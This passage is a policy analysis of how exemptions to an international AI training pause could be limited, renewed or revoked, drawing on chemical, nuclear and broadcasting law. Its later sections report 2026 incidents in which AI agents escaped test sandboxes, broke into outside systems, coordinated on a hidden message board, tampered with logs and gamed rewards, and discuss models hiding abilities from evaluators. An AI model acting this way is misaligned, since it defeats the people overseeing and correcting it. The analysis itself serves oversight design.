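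Inspectors could compare two independent estimates of the computation used in training, one from the chips, using the formula above, and one from the model's design. For many language models, the computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the individual numbers in the weights and tokens are the fragments of text used in training. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 21 trillion tokens needs about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chip records showed twice as much, the company would have to explain the difference. The shortcut works for some "dense" models, which use all their weights on every token, but other designs need their own calculation.

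When a company rents chips, the cloud provider has records of their use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes "compute accounting", in which the provider estimates how much computation a customer has used. No single job can have used more than the total, so a customer whose total is below its compute budget cannot have exceeded it on those chips, and the provider can establish this without looking at the customer's code. A total above the budget is less informative, because the customer might have done one large run, several small ones, or no training at all if it used the chips to serve its own customers. The provider would then need a way to tell these activities apart. An exemption holder could also cheat by splitting its work between two providers, unless they pooled their figures.

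The MIRI draft relies on human inspectors instead. Before the American and Chinese inspectors approve a run, the state must give the Technical Body an estimate of the total computation, all the training code and supervised access to all the data. This arrangement is intrusive, but it is the most likely to catch a false count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) sets a less intrusive ideal of verification by a range of outside parties, under protocols that protect trade secrets.

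An authority enforcing a compute budget would need to measure compute during the training run rather than wait for letters from developers. It could do this through inspectors or perhaps through chips that need a licence to run. European law is some distance from this. Developers are supposed to estimate their total compute before the main run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if it will pass 10^25 FLOP. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

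### Better algorithms stretch a fixed budget

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a company that leaves its permitted 5 × 10^25 FLOP unused for a year can then do what would have taken 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, without any change to its permit.

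It is very uncertain how fast the computation needed for a given ability falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate of a two- to sixfold reduction a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less computation, and found yearly reductions between twofold and 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The paper describes this method as quite unreliable and short of data.

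| Yearly gain in efficiency | Work that 5 × 10^25 FLOP does after a year's wait, in FLOP at the original efficiency |
|---|---|
| 2× | 1 × 10^26 |
| 3× | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 6× | 3 × 10^26 |
| 10× | 5 × 10^26 |

At 400× the answer would be 2 × 10^28, which is better evidence of a weak method than of a real danger.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that improvements that help equally at every scale account for only a minor share of the gains, and that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on which older algorithm the researcher compares against. This is a reason to distrust any single rate. One measured on the largest models, for example, may be wrong for a medical model a tenth of the size. The findings also suggest that progress would slow if nobody could train large models, although this is an inference, since nobody has tried such a pause.

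Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, according to research cited by Scher and colleagues. That is roughly two years of average progress in one step. An exemption holder with an unspent compute budget when such a discovery was made could do much more with it than the authority had meant to allow.

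An authority could compensate by shrinking the unspent part of a budget. To cancel out a threefold yearly gain, it would have to remove about 9% of that part each month. But the holder would dispute the rate of gain, and the evidence would support several estimates. The MIRI draft has another safeguard, which is that every run above 10^22 FLOP must use only techniques on an approved list. A holder who waited would then gain only from techniques the Technical Body had added to the list in the meantime. An end date on the budget is a cruder but simpler safeguard that limits how long anyone can wait.

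### Evaluation checkpoints

An evaluation checkpoint is a point in a training run where the model must pass stated tests before training may continue. Tests at least measure something about the model itself, whereas dates and compute budgets are proxies for how dangerous it might be.

The authority could space checkpoints by time or by computation. With a test every ten days, the company in the example would do 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP between tests, or twice that if it doubled its chips. With a test after every 10^25 FLOP, the amount of training between tests would be the same on any hardware. The company would then be tested about every six days with 50,000 chips, or about every three days with 100,000.

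An authority might prefer to require a test each time a model's training compute doubles, rather than after every 10^25 operations, because the second 10^25 doubles the total while the fifth adds only a quarter. The last two tests would then be at 2.5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations, fifteen days apart, with half of all the training between them. Equal steps look safer for a run near the frontier, because the most capable versions come last.

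Testing is expensive if training has to stop for it. *Training Compute Thresholds* put the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million in 2024. At that rate, the run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would cost $35 million, or $1.2 million a day. Four halts of three days each would add about $14 million if idle chips cost as much as busy ones. Prices have probably fallen since, but the halts would add a similar proportion to the total. The company could instead keep training while the testers examine a snapshot, but the model would change before the verdict, as it would during a renewal review. Three days of training would add about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

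The pass criteria are the hardest part to write. They could set a ceiling on dangerous abilities, such as a rule that the model must not give useful help with making a biological weapon. For a medical exemption, the authority might also require the model to stay narrow. There is a precedent in the Commission's guidelines, under which a model trained on 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech or predict the weather is not "general-purpose" if it can do only a narrow set of tasks competently. However, the Commission thought it infeasible to list the abilities that make a model general, so it used a compute threshold as its main indicator. Anyone drafting pass criteria would face the same problem.

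The standard also has to stay fixed. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so the level rises as the field advances. That makes sense for a law about the frontier, but an exemption with a ceiling defined this way would allow a more dangerous model every few months.

The holder could run the tests, since it knows its model best, but its own results would then determine whether it could continue. The MIRI draft lets the Technical Body demand snapshots, which it could then test itself. Private evaluators could also do the testing, but the European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that this field was still developing and that evaluators' methods might at first be inconsistent. Two competent testers could therefore disagree about the same snapshot, so the exemption would have to specify whose result counts and which version of the test they use.

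Even an honest tester can miss much of what a model can do. A snapshot from the middle of a run has usually not had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, so it may do badly on questions that the finished product would answer well. Results also depend on how much computation the model uses while working on a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can now improve a trained model by giving it more computation at this stage. A holder could pass the test with a small allowance and sell the model with a large one. The holder could also train the model to fail the tested tasks, then restore the ability with little further training after the last checkpoint.

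Another problem is that a model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use may behave well only in the test. Its score would then be poor evidence of how it behaves afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite several studies in which leading models exploited unintended shortcuts in their tasks and misled users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

Capability tests also become less useful once most new models score close to the maximum, because they can no longer distinguish a model that is slightly better than its predecessors from one that is far better. The authority would then need harder tests, possibly in the middle of an exemption, and the holder could fairly complain that the terms had changed.

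Testing is still useful, because if a model helps a tester design a weapon, the authority knows the model can do so. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the testers may not have found the right question. It would be reasonable to end an exemption early if a model fails, but unwise to extend one past its date or compute limit because a model passes.

### Ending at whichever limit comes first

The obvious approach is to use all three measures and end the exemption when the holder reaches any one limit. For example, the company's exemption might last sixty days, with a budget of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a three-day halt for tests after each 10^25 FLOP except the last.

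| Course of events | What ends the exemption | When | Training done |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run goes to plan | Budget | Day 41 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The company doubles its chips before it starts | Budget | Day 27 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Half the chips are out of action throughout | Date | Day 60 | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The company waits until day 50 for a better algorithm | Date | Day 60 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
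| The model fails its second test | Test | Day 18 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |

Each limit makes up for a weakness in another. Under the compute budget, extra chips only save time, and the expiry date discourages waiting. The tests give the authority a chance to notice a dangerous model that is still well within both the compute budget and the expiry date.

The disadvantages fall mainly on the holder. In the third row, the company loses almost a fifth of its budget to broken chips and spends twelve of its sixty days on tests the authority ordered. It could reasonably argue for adding those twelve days to the end date. If the authority agreed, it would need to set a time limit for its own testers, because a slow laboratory could otherwise extend the exemption for months.

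An authority that applies all three limits needs separate evidence for each and could face a dispute over each. Smaller states might struggle to supply the staff. A short exemption for a modest, narrow model may not justify this work, and a compute budget with an end date would probably be enough. Checkpoints are most useful for large general models, including those that a laboratory trains for safety research.

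A test limit also requires somebody to declare that a model has failed, whereas a date or compute limit is reached whether or not officials agree. A numerical pass mark, fixed in advance, would make that declaration nearly automatic. If officials have to weigh the results, their governments can deadlock, as they can over renewal and revocation. The exemption therefore has to specify whether training waits until they agree that the model has passed or continues until they agree that it has failed.

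## Renewal reviews and what happens while a decision is pending

Slow or divided officials cause a similar problem when an exemption is about to expire. If the holder has asked for more time and the authority hasn't answered by the expiry date, the exemption can either lapse or continue until the authority decides. Laws on chemicals, nuclear reactors and radio stations contain both defaults. None of these laws covers AI training, so they are only analogies.

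### From the request to the decision

The European Union restricts lead, mercury and other hazardous substances in electrical equipment under a directive known as RoHS. Its exemptions cover a use rather than a named holder, and for most products they last up to five years. Under *Directive 2011/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), anyone who wants a renewal must apply at least 18 months before expiry. The European Commission then consults manufacturers, recyclers, environmental organisations and others, and should normally decide six months before the exemption ends. According to the Commission's *Exemptions Procedure* page, a decision actually takes 18 to 24 months from application.

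From 13 August 2027 the European Chemicals Agency will assess the applications, on a calendar set by the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2456 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025):

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The Agency checks whether the application is complete | 45 days |
| The applicant supplies anything missing | Up to 60 days |
| Outsiders send in information | 3 months from publication |
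| Expert committees draft opinions, hear the applicant and send final opinions to the Commission | 12 months from a complete application |
| The Commission decides | 9 months from receiving the opinions |

The last two steps add up to 21 months. An applicant who files on the last permitted day could wait until three months after expiry for a decision, even if officials meet every deadline, and an incomplete application could add another three and a half months. EU legislators could accept this because the old exemption stays valid in the meantime. If exemptions to a pause lapsed while a decision was pending, the whole review would need to fit between the filing deadline and the expiry date.

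Renewal reviews may draw few outside comments. When the European Commission reviewed one of the exemptions for lead, a ten-week consultation brought in seven contributions, and the Commission records that industry representatives mainly supported renewal. Rival laboratories and safety organisations would probably have more to say about a large training run, but they would know less about it, since the laboratory doing the training holds most of the evidence.

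Eighteen months is 30% of a five-year exemption. The same share of the six-month medical exemption described earlier, which expires on 30 June, is 54 days, so the company would have to apply for renewal by 7 May. By then it would have known for weeks that chip failures had put the training run behind schedule.

### What the holder has to prove

Laws differ in what they ask about at renewal, and in who loses if the evidence is poor.

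| Test | Example | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing need | Stockholm Convention | The state explains why it needs more time, but nothing defines how much need is enough |
| Lack of alternatives | REACH and RoHS | The applicant shows that no adequate substitute exists |
| Diligence | US permits to build radio stations | The holder shows that it tried to finish and, usually, that something outside its control stopped it |
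| New evidence of risk | REACH | The authority may reopen a permission early, and in practice has to identify what has changed |

REACH, the EU's general law on chemicals (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2006), requires companies to get an authorisation to use certain especially dangerous substances, such as some that cause cancer. Britain has kept the law in amended form. To get an authorisation, a company must show that it adequately controls the risk or, failing that, that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and there are no suitable alternatives.

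At renewal, the company updates its analysis of alternatives, including any relevant research of its own. If a suitable alternative has appeared, the company must submit a plan and timetable for switching. This is a better test than continuing need, which almost any unfinished project could show. The medical company would have to explain why no model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP could do the job, or why it couldn't adapt an existing one. It might struggle to prove that no alternative would work, but it is better placed than the authority to make the comparison.

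Placing the burden of proof on an exemption holder does little to restrain it until someone rules on the evidence. EU courts have put that burden on applicants for chemical authorisations, and have annulled authorisations that the Commission granted on insufficient information. But the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* found that serious doubts about applications tended to remain unresolved for a long time. The Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, was concerned that the first check of an application only established, in the Commission's words, whether "all the boxes have been ticked". She thought some companies might be filing incomplete applications on purpose, because they could use the substance while they waited for a decision.

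### Permission that continues

Article 61 of REACH, in the chapter *Granting of authorisations* (2018), keeps an authorisation valid until the Commission decides to amend or withdraw it, if the holder files its review report at least 18 months before the review period ends. RoHS has the same default, and if the Commission refuses a renewal, the exemption lasts another 12 to 18 months from the date of the refusal.

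The Ombudsman's inquiry shows how slowly an authority can work when users may carry on in the meantime. The Commission has three months to draft a decision after receiving expert opinions on an authorisation, but it took 14.5 months on average. The environmental law group ClientEarth says that more than 90% of applicants had filed early enough to keep using their substance while they waited. Both findings concern REACH applications in general, including first applications, so they are only indirect evidence about renewals. The Commission blamed an unexpectedly large number of applications, disagreements among member states and the work of applying new court rulings. It has also become more cautious about adding substances to the list of those that require authorisation, so a backlog of exemptions can weaken the ban.

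RoHS renewals have had long delays. Exemption 7(c)-II, which allows lead in certain ceramic capacitors, was due to expire for most products in July 2016. Two applicants had asked for a renewal in January 2015, and the exemption continued to apply while the European Commission considered their requests. The Commission records that the next request arrived in December 2019, and it decided on that request only in 2025. The exemption now runs to the end of 2027, according to GreenSoft Technology's *EU RoHS Exemption Renewals Adopted* (2025).

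Under a general rule in American law, a licence for "an activity of a continuing nature" does not expire until the agency has finally decided on its renewal, provided the licensee applied on time and in proper form. The rule is in section 558(c) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, which the National Archives reprints.

In *Pan-Atlantic Steamship Corp. v. Atlantic Coast Line Railroad Co.* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court applied that rule to a very short permit. Pan-Atlantic, a shipping company, had a temporary permit to carry goods between American ports while the Interstate Commerce Commission considered its application for a permanent one. The statute capped temporary permits at 180 days, about the length of the medical exemption. The Commission hadn't finished by then, and it let the service continue, so seven railroads sued. The majority sided with the Commission, partly because its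 proceedings and the court review that followed almost always took more than 180 days. The majority saw no sense in making a company close a business only to reopen it after the hearing.

Three justices dissented. They thought Congress had set the limit partly to make the Commission decide quickly, and that the ruling made the limit "meaningless". The Commission had also issued the temporary permit without giving competitors a hearing, and the permit had since lasted more than two years. The Commission had extended about 19% of all such permits beyond 180 days. For an AI exemption, the dissent's argument is stronger, because a government that agreed to six months of training wouldn't necessarily have agreed to two years.

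### The Indian Point reactors

The best-known American case of continued permission concerns two nuclear reactors at Buchanan, New York. Their operator, Entergy, applied in April 2007 to extend their licences by twenty years. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the original licences were due to expire on 28 September 2013 for Unit 2 and in December 2015 for Unit 3. NRC rules count an application as timely if it arrives at least five years before expiry, and Entergy's met that deadline for both reactors.

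The review still overran. New York State and environmental groups opposed the new licences, and WAMC's *NRC Okays Indian Point Two's Operation With Expired License* (2013) reported that the hearings could take more than another year. The NRC had also not settled a rule on storing spent nuclear fuel. Its staff said this would prevent a renewal before the expiry date, and they expected Unit 2 to run without a renewed licence for "one year or more".

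Unit 2 ran that way for almost five years, and Unit 3 for nearly three. NRC (2018) announced both renewals on 17 September 2018, more than eleven years after the application. By then New York and Entergy had settled, agreeing that Unit 2 would close by April 2020 and Unit 3 a year later, according to Entergy's *NRC Issues Renewed Operating Licenses for Indian Point*. Entergy gave low electricity prices as its main reason for closing them. On that schedule, Unit 2 would operate for nineteen months under its renewed licence, compared with almost five years while the decision was pending, so the default of letting it keep running mattered far more for that reactor than the decision.

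Entergy undertook to complete its renewal commitments for Unit 2 and update the plant's safety documents before the old licence ran out, according to the NRC's letter. World Nuclear News reports in *Regulator approves Indian Point 3 operation* that NRC inspectors checked the equivalent work at Unit 3. An authority can therefore apply a renewal's safety conditions while the decision is still pending. Under a training pause, it could similarly require new tests before any training past the expiry date.

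### Permission that lapses

By contrast, under the wireless rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2011), which regulates American broadcasting, an authorisation ends automatically if the licensee hasn't started service by the construction deadline. A company with a permit for a new radio station gets three years to build it. Broadcast Law Blog's *FCC Refuses to Grant Leniency on Construction of New Radio Station* (2012) lists the few causes that pause this period: natural disasters, an appeal over local planning permission and a legal challenge to the permit. Otherwise, the FCC very rarely waives the deadline, and usually only for a station that is a few days late.

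Section 558(c) does not keep these permits in force while a decision is pending. In the D.C. Circuit's *Miami Mds Company v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994), two companies had permits to build a type of microwave station, and each had already received at least one extension. In 1988 FCC staff refused them more time because they had not been diligent. Both then ordered equipment and finished building within two months. They argued that their permits had continued while the FCC reconsidered. The court disagreed, holding that the rule protects activities that normally continue indefinitely under successive licences, whereas construction is a one-time activity that the companies should have finished by the expiry date.

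A training run looks much more like building a station than operating a reactor, because it has a planned end and the company keeps the product afterwards. An American court might well reach the same conclusion about an exemption for a single run, but a licence to train a series of models would be harder to classify.

The FCC had tightened its rules because companies held permits without building, which kept others off the same frequencies. It found that construction took an average of 28 months where it had granted at least one extension, compared with eight months where it had granted none. That comparison exaggerates the effect of extensions, because companies ask for them when their projects are difficult. The two-month rush to build is stronger evidence that these particular companies could have finished earlier.

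### Methyl bromide and shrinking renewals

A renewal can also allow less than the permission it replaces. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned the production and import of methyl bromide, an ozone-damaging gas that farmers used to sterilise soil, in developed countries from 2005, apart from quarantine treatments and a few other uses. A government that wanted more of the gas for a "critical use" had to nominate the use and a tonnage. A technical committee reviewed the nomination, and the parties to the treaty approved an amount for a particular year, at the end of which the permission expired.

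Decision IX/6, which the parties adopted in 1997, sets the criteria. A government seeking an exemption must show that going without methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market and that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative. It must also show that users are keeping emissions down, that existing stocks are insufficient and that research on substitutes is under way. The applicant bears the burden of proof each time it applies, and the parties can reduce the quantity it requests.

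The United States, the largest user, had approval for about 9,550 tonnes in 2005 and about 235 tonnes in 2016, after which it stopped applying. In later years only a few small critical uses remained, such as growing strawberry plants in Australia and Canada. Better substitutes explain much of the decline, so it can't all be attributed to the yearly review. The separate exemption for quarantine treatments, which has no yearly cap, remained large.

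Compute budgets could shrink in the same way, but would have to shrink faster. The American tonnage fell by about 29% a year on average. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If they did, a holder whose compute budget fell by 29% a year could still do more than twice as much each year as the year before.

### Do renewable exemptions become permanent?

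The usual objection to renewal is that temporary permissions never end, and renewal rates give this some support. All four countries that asked for an extension under the Stockholm and Minamata conventions in 2025 got one. The Commission told the Ombudsman that expert committees had given positive opinions on almost all REACH applications processed so far, although that count covers both new applications and renewals. The capacitor exemption is still in force a decade after its first expiry date.

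But those rates leave out holders that never apply. Ten of the thirteen Minamata parties with product exemptions let all of them lapse. Methyl bromide use shrank to very little without a dramatic refusal. In 2025 the European Commission did refuse to renew an exemption, for lead in steel. Applicants had requested the renewal in January 2020, according to the Commission's records, and the exemption was to expire twelve months after the refusal (European Commission, 2025). The use therefore remained lawful for almost seven years after the application.

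Temporary permissions seem to become permanent mainly because decisions are slow and the holder can continue by default while waiting, and less because the decisions are lenient. A limit on the number of renewals would not have helped at the Indian Point nuclear plant, where Unit 2 ran for almost five years after its original license expired before it received its first renewal.

Defenders of renewal reply that a hard stop is also dangerous, because it leads holders to rush or hide what they are doing. There is some evidence for this. The two companies in the Miami case rushed. Lerman Senter's *FCC Clarifies that Temporarily Constructed Facilities Are Insufficient for License Applications* describes another case, in which a permit holder put up an antenna that wasn't on the approved tower, at a site where the landlord hadn't given it permission to build. It admitted this only when the FCC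 asked, and lost the permit.

These are only two cases, and in both the regulator won. The FCC disregarded work that the Miami companies did after the refusal, which removed much of the reward for rushing. An AI authority could likewise give no credit at renewal for training done after expiry. However, the effectiveness of a hard stop would depend on monitoring, because secret training at a data centre that also does lawful work is harder to see from outside than an antenna.

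### A run that expires four-fifths complete

In the medical example, the company reaches 30 June with 4 × 10^24 of its 5 × 10^24 FLOP done. It applied for more time in April, and the authority hasn't answered. At its current pace it needs about 45 more days.

If the exemption continues, the company finishes training in mid-August. An authority that decides at the end of August is too late to stop the training, though it could perhaps still refuse use of the finished model. The outcome would be worse if the waiting period suspended the compute budget as well as the expiry date, because a year's delay would then allow another 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Any rule that extends the date should leave the budget in force.

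If the exemption lapses, the company stops on 30 June and saves a snapshot. If the authority approves the request at the end of August, the company can resume and finish in mid-October. It loses two months, and it may pay for idle chips unless it can find lawful work for them. The delay hurts the company, but less than the Supreme Court had in mind for a shipping line, which would lose its customers while it waited. Stopping a training run loses almost no completed work, but if the run continues and the authority later refuses the request, nobody can undo the training.

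Lapse is therefore the better default for a training pause. Its main weakness is that an official who wants to stop a rival's run could leave the application unread. MIRI's earlier draft instead treated thirty days of silence as approval for medium-sized runs. A compromise would be to let the exemption lapse but set the authority a deadline for deciding. If it missed the deadline, it would have to publish its reasons, and the applicant would get a quick appeal. This wouldn't resolve a deliberate deadlock between governments, but it would make the deadlock public.

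Negotiators could also allow a short completion period after expiry, and the case for it is fairly strong in this example. The company already has a model trained with four times the pause's limit, so stopping the training run at 80% prevents only part of the danger. The snapshot may also lack later training that makes the model safer to use. A company that knows it can finish lawfully also has less reason to skip tests in June or to carry on secretly in July.

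However, every holder would plan around the later date, so a 45-day grace period would soon become part of the exemption. The unfinished fifth of a run can also be very large. For the frontier run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP discussed earlier, it would be 10^25 FLOP, or ten times the limit for everyone else, and it would produce the most capable version of the model. Copying the RoHS run-off period would be especially unwise. Its 12 to 18 months would become roughly 36 to 55 days when scaled from a five-year exemption to a six-month one, and the medical company could then finish its run even after an outright refusal.

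A completion period is easier to defend if the exemption defines it in advance and measures it in FLOP. It could cover only the unused part of the original compute budget, up to a fixed ceiling such as 10^24 FLOP. The holder would have to document why training was unfinished, and only causes such as hardware failures or halts that the authority ordered would qualify. The model would also have to pass a new test on the expiry date. Under those terms, the medical company could finish, but the frontier laboratory would need a new decision for most of its remaining training.

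## Grounds for revoking an exemption before the run ends

Revocation takes away time and computation that the authority has granted, whereas expiry and refusal of renewal end an exemption on a date the holder already knew. Holders will therefore want the agreement to list the grounds for revocation, and governments that fear a training run will want that list to be long.

The authority could probably revoke an exemption early on five grounds. The holder may have made false statements in its application, broken the exemption's conditions or failed to keep the model secure. Testers may find a dangerous ability or dangerous behaviour in the model. Research elsewhere may also show that this kind of training is riskier than the authority believed, even though the holder has done nothing wrong.

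### The list in the Atomic Energy Act

American nuclear law has a short list of this kind, which applies to AI only by analogy. Section 186(a) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, lets the NRC revoke a licence for any of four reasons:

- The application, or a statement of fact that the Act requires, contained a material false statement.
- The application, a report, a record, an inspection or "other means" revealed conditions that would justify refusing the licence if the holder were applying for the first time.
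- The holder failed to build or operate the facility as its permit, licence or technical specifications require.
- The holder violated the Act or one of the Commission's regulations.

The rule allowing revocation over conditions that would have barred the original licence is probably the most useful for a training pause. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the authority has to base an exemption on a forecast of the model's abilities. Testers might find during the run that a medical model can help design a virus, an ability the authority would never have approved. A rule like this would allow it to revoke the exemption, even if the company had applied honestly and complied with every term since.

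The rule also covers conditions that the application revealed, so officials could revoke an exemption over something they had overlooked. Negotiators could limit the rule to facts that the authority did not know when it granted the exemption. They would also need a clear test for granting exemptions. The MIRI draft allows exemptions for activities that the Director-General deems safe, and under that test a change of mind could justify revocation.

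Under Section 187, the terms of existing licences can change when Congress amends the Act or the Commission issues new regulations, even if the holder is not at fault. The Commission may also suspend or modify a licence on the same grounds as revoking it, under its rule for materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, which FindLaw reproduces. A parallel rule for natural uranium and thorium, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Modification and revocation of licenses* (2010), lets the Commission revoke, suspend or modify a licence "in whole or in part". An AI authority with that power could withdraw permission for one training method and leave the rest of the exemption in force.

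### False statements and broken conditions

Inspectors can often prove that a statement was false without evaluating the model. If the medical company said it would train only on scans and patient records, a collection of virology papers in the training data would show that the statement was false. Inspectors would still have to show that it was material, meaning that the truth could have changed the authority's decision or the conditions it set.

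Honest mistakes are harder to deal with. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run because a model had got past the limits on its internet access. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. If OpenAI had said so in an application for an exemption, the statement would have been false but presumably sincere.

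Section 186 doesn't mention intent, so a rule with the same wording would put the exemption at risk even for an honest error. Companies would respond by promising as little as possible, and the authority would learn less about their safeguards. It seems better to reserve revocation for statements that the holder knew were false or had not bothered to check, and to respond to an honest error with a halt and new conditions. A deliberate lie is more serious because the authority depends on the holder's records for much of its other evidence.

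A holder that has used its whole compute budget has no exemption left to revoke, so revocation applies to breaches before that point, such as skipping an evaluation checkpoint or hiding computation by renting chips from a second provider. Chip records and the providers' accounts could prove such breaches during the run. The rule would need to tolerate small overruns between checkpoints, because a slow shutdown could cause one. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example use 1% of a budget of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours.

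A company can also use a forbidden training method by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic tries not to train on that text because doing so might teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that misconfigured software had caused a fraction of its runs to train on this written reasoning anyway. The company found the problem by checking its own work. Few holders would look for such mistakes if finding one meant losing their exemption.

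Anthropic also used a milder remedy than revocation. In February 2026 it noticed that its model Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier snapshot. An authority could order the same rollback after a breach. The holder would lose the work done with the forbidden method and keep the rest, and the discarded computation should still count towards its compute budget.

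### Theft of the weights

If someone steals the model's weights, the authority should halt training at once, because a thief who still has access could take each later, more capable snapshot. Revocation can't recover the weights already stolen. The first evidence of theft might be an unexplained transfer of a very large file, or a copy of the model on someone else's computers.

Revoking an exemption after a theft adds little unless the holder was careless, for example by leaving a known weakness open. Automatic revocation would also give the holder a reason to hide the theft from the body best placed to warn others. A better rule would suspend the exemption after a theft and revoke it if the holder failed to report the theft promptly.

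### What made companies stop in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own training in 2026, mostly because of how their models behaved. No authority ordered these halts, so they are evidence of what alarms developers but only indirect evidence of how officials would decide.

| Trigger | What stopped | What resumed |
|---|---|---|
| July: OpenAI's models break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | The tests involved, then all training and use of the main model responsible | Other work, case by case; OpenAI locked away this model's weights |
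| August: that incident, and signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, has dangerous cyber abilities | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run for longer | The largest run on 28 August; some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September |
| 20 September: an OpenAI model gets past network filtering | The affected run, then all training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Training on 1 October, but not of the affected model |
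| 30 July: Anthropic discloses that its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three tests | Outside cyber tests, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks | The tests and most reinforcement learning by 31 August; some high-risk training tasks were still on hold |

Before July, OpenAI missed several chances to stop cybersecurity tests of its agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The company believed the test system was isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet and using an improvised message board. An alarm on 27 June led staff to discover similar activity, but OpenAI's technical report on the incident records that the responders saw no need to stop the test.

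After an outage, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and made the connection the next day. It did not finish shutting everything down until 29 July because it had missed one more snapshot from the same family of models.

Concern about cyber capabilities was a second cause of the August holds. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause.

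Accounts differ on what triggered the September pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, linked it to agents that had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer, which OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Business Standard, concerned the network failure of 20 September. The company expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

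OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after a security overhaul, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes offline training environments and attempts by the company's strongest models to break out of them. Anthropic later put off its next model until January, which was a separate delay.

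Almost all of these stops were suspensions. The closest to a revocation was OpenAI's decision never to resume training the model from 20 September, even though its reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour.

### Proving that a model is dangerous

Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model has a critical cyber ability if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded on 1 September that Astra met this definition.

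Astra had a perfect score on a public test of attack skills, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. The company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and also asked experts to assess the model. It took 25 days to get from suspicion to a finding. In that time, the 50,000 chips in the example could do about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, most of their permitted run. An authority that had to prove a dangerous ability before halting training would often be too late.

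Evidence of what a model can do does not show what it will try to do, so behaviour needs separate evidence. OpenAI built a simulation of the July tests, with its usual cyber safeguards off, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and less capable model, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. An agreement needs grounds based on both ability and behaviour, because the first alone would have stopped only Astra and the second alone only Sol.

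Astra's clean result is only modestly reassuring, because OpenAI ran the test itself and a model may behave differently outside a test. Anthropic found that its own pre-release checks had not shown misalignment as severe as its July incidents revealed.

The holder's records may also be unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry into the July incident by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that some had tried to tamper with logs.

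In October, METR and Redwood reported a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood had verified this. Inspectors would therefore want their own copy of the logs, on a system that the model can't reach.

According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that fully investigating a model's misbehaviour and its causes could take weeks or months, while the run in the example lasts 29 days. Even with good records, revocation would often have to wait until the investigators finished, but a suspension could start once a few basic facts were known. If investigators then found that the fault came from a recent stage of training, the holder could go back to an earlier snapshot. Revocation makes more sense if the behaviour returns after a repair, or if the holder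 can't contain an ability that would have barred the exemption.

### New evidence with no fault by the holder

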